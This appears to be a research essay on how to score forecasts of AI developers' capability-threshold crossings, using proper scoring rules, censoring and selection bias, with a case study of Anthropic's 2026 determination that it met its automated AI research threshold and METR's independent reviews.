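Suppose the threshold is still uncrossed at the review in month 18. A was wrong from month 12 to month 18, so it scores 6. B scores ∫₀¹⁸ (z/24)² dz, or about 3.4. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for an uncrossed threshold is −ln(1 − F(c)). B gave a crossing after month 18 a 25 per cent chance, so it scores 1.4. A gave it no chance, so its penalty is infinite.

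The shortened score doesn't measure the part of the forecast that falls after the review date. A forecaster who named month 20 and one who said "never" both score 0 in month 18. Jonkers and colleagues point out that a two-year study likewise can't check a five-year risk. Reviewers should therefore keep the question open and score it again later.

The cut-off date has to apply to crossed thresholds as well. In *Countdown Regression* (2018), Avati and colleagues proposed using the full CRPS for events that had happened and the shortened one for the rest, and they believed the result was proper. Rindt and colleagues showed in *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) that it was not. Suppose a forecaster shares B's beliefs and expects a review in month 18. If the threshold is still uncrossed then, the probability they gave to months 18 to 24 adds nothing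 to their penalty. If the crossing has happened, that probability increases the penalty, and increases it more the later they placed it. They would therefore score best by putting all the remaining 25 per cent just after month 18, even though they don't believe the crossing is especially likely then.

Organizers should also fix the review date in advance. If a developer replaces a threshold because its models are about to cross it, the record ends early in the cases where a crossing was near. Jonkers and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover this, because it requires that, after accounting for known factors, when observation ends is unrelated to when the crossing happens. In general, organizers can't tell from the remaining data how large the resulting distortion is.

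Scoring forecasters only on the thresholds that were crossed favours whoever gives the highest probabilities. Suppose ten thresholds each have a 30 per cent chance of being crossed within a year, and three are crossed. One forecaster gave 30 per cent for every threshold and another gave 90. If only the three crossings count, the second forecaster scores better, even though the first gave the correct probabilities.

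| | Said 30% | Said 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score, all ten thresholds | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Average Brier score, the three crossed thresholds only | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The forecaster who knew the true probabilities wins easily on the full record but loses badly on the shortened one. The same bias affects forecasts of dates. If reviewers drop every threshold that hasn't been crossed by month 12, a forecaster with B's beliefs would do best to spread the probability over months 0 to 12, which moves the average predicted date from month 12 to month 6.

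Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, demonstrated the effect by simulating 10,000 outcomes. They compared a forecaster who knew the best possible distribution for each outcome with an "extremist" whose forecasts were always far too high. Across all outcomes, the ideal forecaster did better, with an average CRPS of 0.46 against the extremist's 2.05. On the highest 5 per cent of outcomes alone, the extremist scored better, with 0.79 against 0.96. When forecasts are reviewed only after extreme outcomes, Lerch and colleagues write, "always predicting calamity" is a worthwhile strategy. The incentive is strong because a false alarm carries no penalty. If the disaster doesn't happen, nobody checks the forecast, as *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains.

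People do judge forecasters this way. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court cleared the scientists three years later.

Reviewers who care most about dangerous cases can instead select them by forecast. For example, they could look at every time a forecaster gave a crossing more than a 50 per cent chance and count how many crossings followed. That selection doesn't depend on the outcome, so it gives no advantage to forecasters who raise false alarms.

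### What a score means for a developer's decision

A developer doesn't need a good CRPS for its own sake. It needs to know whether to act. Suppose an action, such as bringing forward a safeguards programme, costs K and would prevent a loss of L if the crossing happens. Acting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than K, which means when

p > K / L

This ratio is the developer's cut-off. If the programme costs $2 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, the cut-off is 2 per cent. The same reasoning applied to the readiness date, where a large loss from being late justified choosing an early percentile.

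A developer with a cut-off of 2 per cent does the same thing whether the forecast is 3 per cent or 60. A forecast harms it only by falling on the wrong side of 2 per cent. Write θ for the cut-off, measure losses as a fraction of L, and compare the developer with one who knew the outcome in advance. Then

- if the developer acts and no crossing happens, it has wasted θ;
- if it doesn't act and the crossing happens, it has lost 1 − θ, because it suffers the whole loss but saved the cost of acting;
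- otherwise it has lost nothing.

Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connected these losses to scoring rules. Under mild technical conditions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of them over all possible cut-offs. Writing S_θ(p, y) for the loss just described and w(θ) for the weight on each cut-off,

S(p, y) = ∫₀¹ S_θ(p, y) w(θ) dθ

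The weights needn't add up to 1, so this is a weighted sum rather than a weighted average. The Brier score has the constant weight w(θ) = 2. If no crossing happens, every developer with a cut-off below p has acted unnecessarily, and the total is ∫₀ᵖ 2θ dθ = p², which is the Brier penalty for that outcome. If the crossing happens, every developer with a cut-off above p has failed to act, and the total is ∫ₚ¹ 2(1 − θ) dθ = (1 − p)², which is again the Brier penalty.

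The logarithmic score gives a cut-off θ the weight 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which is 4 at 50 per cent and about 51 at 2 per cent. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checks this weighting numerically in a simulated betting game. One forecasting method fell short of the ideal by 0.0891 bits per round on the logarithmic score, and the weighted sum of its losses over all cut-offs was the same.

A Brier score therefore measures how useful a forecaster would be to developers whose cut-offs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. The cut-offs of developers who face catastrophic losses are not spread this way. If they are all below 5 per cent, 95 per cent of the weight in the Brier score falls on cut-offs that none of these developers use.

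### When the forecaster with the better score is the worse adviser

Suppose two forecasters, C and D, answer the same 100 questions about whether a threshold will be crossed within six months. A crossing looks unlikely in 50 of the questions, and 4 of those end in a crossing. It looks more likely in the other 50, and 25 of those end in a crossing.

D gives every quiet question 8 per cent and every active one 50 per cent. These forecasts match how often crossings happen in each group, but they don't distinguish between active questions. C does this better, giving 80 per cent to 25 active questions, of which 20 end in a crossing, and 20 per cent to the other 25, of which 5 do. But C gives each quiet question only 1 per cent, which is too low.

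C's average Brier score is 0.12 and D's is 0.16. C also does better on the logarithmic score, by 0.44 to 0.49, even though that score puts more weight on low cut-offs. The next table shows how much more a developer would lose by relying on each forecaster for all 100 decisions than by knowing every outcome in advance. Each prevented crossing saves $100 million.

| Cut-off | Cost of acting | Loss using C | Loss using D |
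|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2m | $442m | $142m |
| 5% | $5m | $505m | $355m |
| 10% | $10m | $610m | $610m |
| 30% | $30m | $780m | $1,030m |
| 50% | $50m | $700m | $1,450m |
| 70% | $70m | $620m | $870m |

At a cut-off of 2 per cent, a developer who follows C never acts on a quiet question, and the four crossings among those questions cost it $392 million. It also wastes $50 million acting on active questions where no crossing occurs. A developer who follows D acts every time and wastes $142 million on 71 false alarms, at $2 million each. D is the better adviser at every cut-off between 1 and 8 per cent, C is better between 20 and 80 per cent, and they tie at all other cut-offs. C has the better average score because it is better over a much wider range, but a developer worried about biological weapons probably has a cut-off between 1 and 8 per cent, where D is better.

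A Murphy diagram plots these losses against the cut-off, with one curve for each forecaster (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015, *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*). A developer can find its cut-off on the horizontal axis and see whose curve is lower there. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, Schervish's result implies that the first forecaster does at least as well under every proper score. If the curves cross, the ranking can depend on the choice of score.

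Forecasters' curves often cross. Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for ten artificial forecasters who each gave probabilities for 21 world events. One forecaster had the lowest losses over a wide range of cut-offs, but another beat all the others at cut-offs from 2 to 4 per cent. Sometimes one forecaster does better at every cut-off. Ehm and colleagues also compared professional forecasters with a simple statistical model on whether the US economy was shrinking in the current quarter. Over 186 quarters, the professionals had lower losses throughout, but the difference was clearly more than luck only at low cut-offs.

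### Putting the weight where the decisions are

A regulator who knows roughly where developers' cut-offs lie can build a score around them. Schervish's result makes this straightforward, because any set of weights that is never negative gives a proper score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes a convenient family with weights proportional to

θ^(α − 1) × (1 − θ)^(β − 1)

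Setting α and β both to 1 gives every cut-off the same weight, as in the Brier score. Making β larger than α moves weight towards low cut-offs, but not necessarily towards the lowest ones. That paper's main example, with α = 2 and β = 4, puts the most weight on a cut-off of 25 per cent and only about 2 per cent of the weight on cut-offs below 5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the Brier score. With α = 1 and β = 19, about 62 per cent of the weight lies below 5 per cent, and D beats C.

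Keeping a little weight on every cut-off gives forecasters a reason to be careful with high probabilities. Counting only cut-offs below, say, 10 per cent would be simpler, and the score would still be proper, but a forecaster would get the same score for saying 20 per cent as for saying 80.

For a whole distribution, reviewers can put weights on dates as well. The threshold-weighted CRPS, from Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, multiplies each of the Brier scores inside the CRPS by a chosen weight v(z):

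Weighted CRPS = ∫ v(z) (F(z) − 1{T ≤ z})² dz

"Threshold" here means a value of the forecast quantity, such as a date, not a capability threshold. A developer whose safeguards take nine months to build might set the weight v(z) to 1 for the first nine months and 0 afterwards. If the crossing came at month 6, Forecaster A from the earlier example would score 3 and B about 1.5. If it came after month 9, A would score 0 and B 0.4. The shortened CRPS for uncrossed capability thresholds is a special case in which the weight drops to 0 at the review date.

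Meteorologists already use this score to evaluate forecasts of dangerous weather. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) uses it to compare an AI weather model with a conventional one on heavy rain, and leaves the weights to be chosen according to the decisions users face.

The weights have to apply to every possible date, whether or not the crossing happened then. Multiplying the finished score by a weight that depends on the actual outcome would bring back the bias from dropping uncrossed thresholds. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the ideal forecaster again scored better than the extremist under the threshold-weighted CRPS, by 0.018 to 0.575, even though that score counted only the range of extreme values.

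### How many crossings would it take to compare forecasters?

Whatever score reviewers choose, they will have very few outcomes to apply it to, because a safety framework names only a handful of capability thresholds and each developer can have only one first crossing of each. Even the apparent crossings may lack a clear date, because in 2025 developers only assumed, as a precaution, that their models had crossed a threshold.

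It is hard to tell skill from luck when forecasts cover only a few thresholds. Suppose each threshold has a 20 per cent chance of being crossed within a year. One forecaster gives each a 20 per cent chance and another gives each 50 per cent. With five independent thresholds, the forecaster who says 50 gets the better (lower) average Brier score about 26 per cent of the time. With twenty, this falls to about 3 per cent.

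Crossings of real thresholds aren't independent, because one advance could carry several models over several thresholds. At the extreme, if all twenty crossings happen together or not at all, the worse forecaster comes out ahead 20 per cent of the time, just as with a single threshold. Asking about the same threshold at four dates has a similar limitation, since the four answers depend on one event.

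In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus simulated forecasters of differing skill. A perfect forecaster always gave the true probability, while the others added random errors of various sizes to it. With 50 independent questions, a forecaster whose errors averaged 6.5 percentage points still beat the perfect one on the logarithmic score about 24 per cent of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test found a significant difference less than half the time.

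Weighted scores don't solve this. Lerch and colleagues found that emphasizing extreme outcomes generally did not make it easier to tell a correct forecast from a flawed one. In their main experiment, the ordinary logarithmic score came close to the best power that any test could have, because it uses information from every outcome, while a weighted score discards some of it. For developers with a low cut-off, a score weighted towards their own decisions measures what they care about, but it may take even longer to show which forecaster is better.

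Each uncrossed threshold is some evidence against forecasters who expected an early crossing. Reviewers can also score forecasters on questions that resolve more often, such as how the next model will do on a published test. This could build a record of 50 or 100 questions within a few years, but a forecaster who predicts test results well may still misjudge when a model will give real help to someone trying to make a weapon.

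## How can anyone tell that a threshold has been crossed?

Every scoring rule needs an outcome to compare with the forecast. Anyone can check a rainfall forecast against a gauge, but for a capability threshold, the developer usually writes the definition, holds the evidence and decides whether a model has crossed it. Resolution, the decision about what happened, is then a judgment by a party with a stake in the result.

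In 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether it had crossed its threshold for automated AI research. Well-informed people disagreed for months. In November Anthropic decided that it had crossed the threshold, and based that decision on future models.

### Three kinds of trigger

A developer can declare a crossing because it has measured one, because it can't rule one out, or because it expects one.

A measured crossing, in which the developer tests a model and finds that it can do what the threshold describes, is the easiest to score. But the test is only a proxy for the threshold, since nobody checks a biological threshold by having novices make a weapon. Anthropic's early policy relied on tests chosen in advance. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company dropped them in October 2024 because they could miss new risks or be too cautious,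 and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand.

Anthropic instead began to require a positive argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. If staff can't make that argument, they haven't ruled out a crossing, and a cautious developer then acts as if the model has crossed. Developers did this with the three 2025 models that they treated as possibly past the biological threshold.

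Under this standard, the date of the crossing depends on the tests as well as the model. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not use them to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A rule that required the tests alone to rule out a crossing would have recorded one that METR thought unlikely. In February, Anthropic had ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the research threshold, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. The problem will probably get worse, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in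 November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

An expected crossing needs no model that meets the definition. The developer declares it because of what it thinks its next models will do.

The choice of trigger can move the date on which a crossing is declared by many months. Suppose a developer's best estimate of its models' ability is 50 points today and rises by 3 points a month, with a standard error of 5 points on each estimate. The threshold is 80 points. If the estimates are right on average, the models reach the threshold in month 10.

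| Trigger | The developer declares a crossing when | Estimated score | Month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | it expects to reach 80 within six months | 62 | 4 |
| Not ruled out | the chance of being past 80 reaches 5% | 71.8 | 7.3 |
| Measured | the chance of being past 80 reaches 95% | 88.2 | 12.7 |

A forecaster who named month 10 would have predicted the models' progress perfectly, yet would get a CRPS of 6 months under the expected trigger and 2.7 under either of the others. Better tests would also change the dates, even if the models stayed the same. If the standard error were halved, the developer could rule out a crossing until month 8.6 instead of 7.3, and would measure one in month 11.4 instead of 12.7.

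### What Anthropic's threshold requires

Version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. The first is that Anthropic's models can replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second, which the dispute was about, is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

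Anthropic considers a dramatic acceleration to have occurred if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". It compares progress with both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. The company must also find it "plausible" that much of the speed-up comes from automating research or engineering rather than from extra staff or computing power. It must also seem likely that progress would accelerate even more if the trend continued.

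The definition therefore mixes all three triggers. "Observe" calls for a measurement and "expect" for a forecast. "Plausible" sets a low standard for the cause, which is met unless Anthropic can more or less rule out automation.

Doubling the rate of progress is a bigger change than it sounds. In a footnote, Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute grows 3-fold and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a 9-fold gain in effective compute. Two such years multiply to 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate means fitting both years into one, so the annual gain becomes about 81-fold, not 18-fold. More generally, if progress runs at k times the baseline rate, the annual gain in this example is

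9ᵏ

An acceleration of 1.5 gives a 27-fold gain, and an acceleration of 1.9 gives 65-fold.

Researchers' productivity would have to rise by much more than a factor of two to produce this. If compute still grows 3-fold, algorithms have to supply the other 27-fold gain. Since 27 is 3³, algorithmic progress has to run three times as fast. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, carries the calculation further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that progress in algorithms depends equally on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments:

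progress in algorithms ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, tripling the left side takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates four to nine times, and perhaps ten after researchers have spent several months using up the easier ideas.

A company could report a large rise in productivity and still fall short of the threshold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. But shipping more code does not necessarily speed up research, and even an eightfold gain in research labour might not double overall progress.

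Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI research several times since adding it in October 2024. It split the threshold into two levels in March 2025, and in February 2026 it introduced a version about compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April it clarified that this meant progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only restored progress to its old pace, even if progress would have been half as fast without them. It acknowledged in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

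### What "less than 2" conceals

On 14 August Anthropic published its second risk report, covering February to July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary published the next day, the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Zinner (2026) recounts in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told the public its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

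The private version put the figure closer to the threshold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read the private report, calculated that the figures for one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

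If a company's progress speeds up by a factor of 2, it makes what used to be a year's progress in 183 days. At a factor of 1.97, it takes 185 days. No available measurement could detect a difference of two or three days, yet the public wording placed the company on one side of the threshold.

That wording would also have fit very different estimates. The next table gives, for several central estimates, the probability that the true factor exceeds 2. It assumes the uncertainty is log-normal, with the same spread as the interval METR later published for its own estimate.

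| Central estimate | Is it "less than 2"? | Chance the true factor exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Yes | under 0.1% |
| 1.5 | Yes | 4% |
| 1.7 | Yes | 15% |
| 1.9 | Yes | 37% |
| 1.97 | Yes | 46% |

Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so its own probability may have been below 46 per cent. But a government that would take precautions at a 10 per cent chance needs to know whether the estimate is 1.5 or 1.97, and the public statement did not include the figure.

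On 5 November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold by then. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

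### METR's own estimate

METR released a second study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The study measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Brinsa reports that scores after October 2025 rose at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

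Whether 1.9 counts as "about 2" or "not yet 2" depends on how the uncertainty is spread. Suppose the interval covers 95 per cent of the probability and is normal in logarithms. Its standard deviation is then

σ = (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.159

If the distribution is centred on 1.9, the probability that the true factor exceeds 2 is

1 − Φ((ln 2 − ln 1.9) / 0.159) ≈ 0.37

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. But 1.9 isn't in the middle of the interval, even in logarithms. The midpoint is √(1.5 × 2.8), or about 2.05, and a distribution centred there gives a probability of 0.56. The same published estimate can therefore support "probably not crossed" or "probably crossed", depending on a choice that few readers would notice.

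The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other choices affect the estimate more. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. With the 9-fold baseline from the earlier example, that range corresponds to an annual gain of anywhere from 11-fold to 585-fold. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that including models from other companies lowers the estimate to 1.4.

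The estimate also rose as it covered more models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it went from at least 1.5 in one of Anthropic's autumn model reports to 1.7 in another, then to 1.9 once METR had added recent unreleased models. An outsider with access only to the public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once and then returned to its old rate.

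The baseline is also a problem. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic's policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended period before AI contributed much. If progress in that period was 10 per cent faster than in METR's baseline, the ratio of the recent rate to the earlier one falls from 1.9 to 1.73, and the chance of a doubling falls from 37 per cent to 18 per cent.

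METR's team considered evidence beyond the index. Most of them thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though neither 1.3 nor 3 times would have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up in October to AI, but stressed that this estimate was subjective. If the acceleration was 1.9 times, AI would have added about 0.7 and other factors about 0.2. The policy requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so there was less doubt about the cause of the speed-up than about its size.

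Headlines leave out most of these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. Someone who used that report to resolve a forecast would probably have concluded that the threshold had been crossed.

After reading Anthropic's policy and the public version of METR's assessment, Cotra wrote on 6 November that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She had not seen the redacted evidence, which limits how much her conclusion can establish about whether the threshold was crossed. But it does show that a careful reader could apply the published wording and disagree with the company.

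### How "may imminently" became "have met"

Anthropic made its clearest public statements on the matter in the documents for its stock-market listing. The original filing, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), submitted on 26 October, warned investors that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes a new passage in which Anthropic wrote that its internal estimates and its expectations for future models indicated that "we may imminently meet" the definition. Anthropic also added that it had previously failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards, which the first version had described only as a hypothetical risk.

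Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, describes the new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic wrote in it that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers.

A day later, Anthropic announced in a second amendment that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also removed a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Zinner points out that the two November statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. Two days after the amendment, he found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom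 or on its policy page, so a forecaster who watched only those pages would have missed the crossing.

Anthropic wrote in the amendment that it was still assessing the data and working out what the determination implied, and that further reports would follow.

The determination leaves it unclear whether Anthropic's policy now requires an outside review of a risk report on its existing models. The policy requires one if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out important information. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated research, so the company's own conclusion determines when it must let outsiders check its reasoning. But Anthropic relied on expectations when it determined that the threshold had been met, one day after stating that its newest released model had not met it.

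### When the forecast is the crossing

Under an "expect" clause, a developer's forecast can itself count as crossing the threshold. Once Anthropic expected a doubling, and the other conditions held, it had met the threshold, whether or not the doubling ever came.

This makes it odd for the developer to forecast its own crossing. Let pₜ be its probability, at time t, that progress will double, and suppose it counts as "expecting" a doubling when pₜ reaches one half. A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities it might hold tomorrow:

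pₜ = E[pₜ₊₁]

If the developer is certain that pₜ₊₁ will be at least one half, then pₜ must already be at least one half, and the crossing has happened. So the developer can't coherently announce that next week it will definitely begin to expect a doubling.

A company that reports "not yet" can still say that it might soon report "yes". Suppose it reports "yes" once it puts the probability that a model has crossed the threshold above 0.5. It sees a 60 per cent chance that next week's evidence will raise its probability to 0.7, and a 40 per cent chance that the evidence will lower it to 0.15. Its probability today is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.48, so it reports "not yet" even though it thinks it will more likely than not report "yes" within days. "May imminently meet" is a reasonable description of that position.

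The clause also doesn't say how soon the doubling has to come or how confident the company has to be. Read literally, it means that a company that expects progress to double in 2035 already meets the first condition, though Anthropic surely doesn't intend this. The EU Code has the same circularity, because a company that uses such a threshold as a risk tier may cross it by telling the AI Office the date by which it expects to do so.

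There is still a good argument for the "expect" clause, because evidence of faster progress arrives late. If the pace of progress doubles today, the company's models will be n months ahead of the old trend after n months. If a composite score is uncertain by about three months' worth of ordinary progress, the gap won't reach twice that uncertainty until month 6, when the company will have made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that the old trend is known exactly. Anthropic has admitted that it recognized an earlier acceleration only afterwards, which suggests that the delay is real. If safeguards then take several more months to build, a threshold that relies on measurement alone would come far too late. Like Google DeepMind's safety buffer, an "expect" clause starts the response before the dangerous ability arrives.

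The main argument against relying on a developer's expectations is that outsiders can't check them if they are unpublished. METR saw Anthropic's "forecasts of metrics for future models", but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from sharing them. Anthropic has not said publicly which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR wrote that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

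His reason is serious, because details of how to speed up AI research could help other companies cross their thresholds sooner. But it applies less to the forecast. Anthropic could publish a probability that progress will have doubled by a given date without explaining how it achieved the speed-up. Outsiders could later use that probability to score its judgment, which they cannot do with a bare statement that it expects a doubling.

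The declaration can also be correct even if the expectation behind it turns out to be wrong. If progress slows next year, it will still be true that Anthropic expected a doubling in November. Outsiders could dispute the declaration only by showing that the company did not believe this or had no good reason to. That may be acceptable in a safety policy, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a late one, but it is a serious defect in a forecasting record, because the recorded outcome would reflect the developer's beliefs rather than actual progress in AI.

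### How to write a definition that can be scored

A forecast needs fixed wording. Anyone asking whether Anthropic will cross its threshold should copy the text of version 3.4 into the question, state which baseline and index to use, and ask about observed and expected crossings separately. They should also specify details the text leaves out, such as the period over which progress has to double and how confident the judge has to be.

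A forecasting question must also specify who decides whether a threshold has been crossed. If the question is whether the developer will report a crossing, it is easy to settle, but the answer depends on the developer's candour as well as the model's capability. The forecasting firm FutureSearch put the chance of a reported crossing at Google DeepMind by late 2027 at roughly 30 per cent, after noting that the company listed its research thresholds as "not reached". That figure could reflect a 50 per cent chance of a crossing and a 60 per cent chance that the company would report it, or a 30 per cent chance of a crossing that the company would be certain to report.

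An outside judge would be better able to separate the two, but only with enough access and independence. The terms of METR's reviews varied during 2026. METR (2026) based its September summary of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, which could also edit the text before METR approved it. October's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it made no redactions. By November METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. A judge with that freedom could announce a verdict even if the evidence remained secret. Outsiders could then score forecasts against the verdict, though they would have to trust it.

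When the evidence is ambiguous, the judge can publish a probability r that the crossing happened instead of ruling yes or no. Organizers can then average a forecast's Brier scores for the two outcomes, weighted by r and 1 − r. A forecaster does best by stating r, for the same reason that the ordinary Brier score is proper. If the judge put the chance of a crossing at 37 per cent, a forecaster who said 37 per cent would score 0.23 and one who said 90 per cent would score 0.51. Forecasters who expect the judge to be biased would still do best by predicting the bias, so this method only helps if the judge is good. But it prevents an excellent forecast from getting a terrible score because of a dispute over whether a result was 1.97 or 2.

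The definition should also say which date counts. METR thought a crossing by 15 July plausible, and Anthropic announced its determination on 10 November. A forecaster who had named 15 July might have been exactly right about when the model crossed the threshold, but would have been 118 days off if the announcement date counted. The announcement date suits questions about what the developer will do, but for questions about capability, the judge should estimate when the crossing happened, even if that takes another six months of data.

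Finally, organizers need a rule for what happens to a question when a developer revises its policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake in the company. Other developers also revise their thresholds. OpenAI, for example, changed its risk categories while a 2025 survey of forecasters was in progress. If a question always follows the latest wording, forecasters have to predict how the policy will be reworded as well as how the technology will advance. Cancelling the question after a revision is no better, because that could remove cases where a crossing was near from the record. The safest rule is to keep the old wording for existing forecasts and open a new question for the new wording.

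A question about observed acceleration at Anthropic might then read:

> Will the named reviewer judge that Anthropic's AI capabilities more likely than not improved at least twice as fast during 2027 as in either baseline defined in version 3.4 of its policy, and that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase? The reviewer will publish a verdict, a probability and an estimated crossing date by 31 March 2028. Later changes to the policy do not affect this question. If the reviewer loses access to the data, a named substitute will decide from the evidence available.

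The wording leaves out the policy's final condition, that continuing the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration, because including it would make the outcome depend on a forecast again. Organizers could ask about that condition separately. The reviewer would still have to decide how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe, so two honest reviewers could disagree. Naming the reviewer before anyone makes a forecast at least prevents people from choosing one after they know which answer they want.

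## How accurate have forecasts of dangerous capabilities been?

Very few people have made forecasts about a developer's capability thresholds that could later be scored. The best public record is a survey that the website AI Digest ran with researchers from the AI Futures Project. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, it asked 421 respondents for the probability that OpenAI would report a higher risk level in each of four areas by the end of 2025. OpenAI's framework at the time had four levels, from low to critical, and the questions concerned a model's level before safeguards. The research group Epoch AI analysed the answers with the organizers after the year ended.

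| Risk area | Change in level | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Medium to high | 30% | Disputed |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

Two of the answers were clear within months. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) records that OpenAI's research agent Deep Research reached medium on cybersecurity and its model o3-mini reached medium on autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the framework with one that has no persuasion category and defines biological risk differently. Binksmith and colleagues therefore announced in May that the two remaining questions would resolve as ambiguous. Epoch AI later counted the CBRN question as a yes, because GPT-5.2 seemed to have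 met the old definition.

The group's score depends heavily on how the CBRN question is counted. On cybersecurity and autonomy alone, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.14. Counting CBRN as a yes raises the average to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time, and counting it as a no lowers it to 0.12. The CBRN question is also the most relevant, because OpenAI's old framework called for added safeguards only once a model reached high, and the two clear outcomes concern lower levels.

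There is a good case that a model reached OpenAI's old high level. In early 2025 OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, and later that year it treated ChatGPT Agent as possibly past its new biological threshold. If a model did reach the old level, the forecasters' probabilities were too low, and their written reasons suggest why. A model could qualify either by enabling an expert to develop a novel threat or by giving enough help to someone with basic training. Many respondents argued that novel threats were unlikely, which was probably right but ruled out only the first route. Someone who gave the first route a 5 per cent chance and the second 40 per cent should have answered at least 40 per cent.

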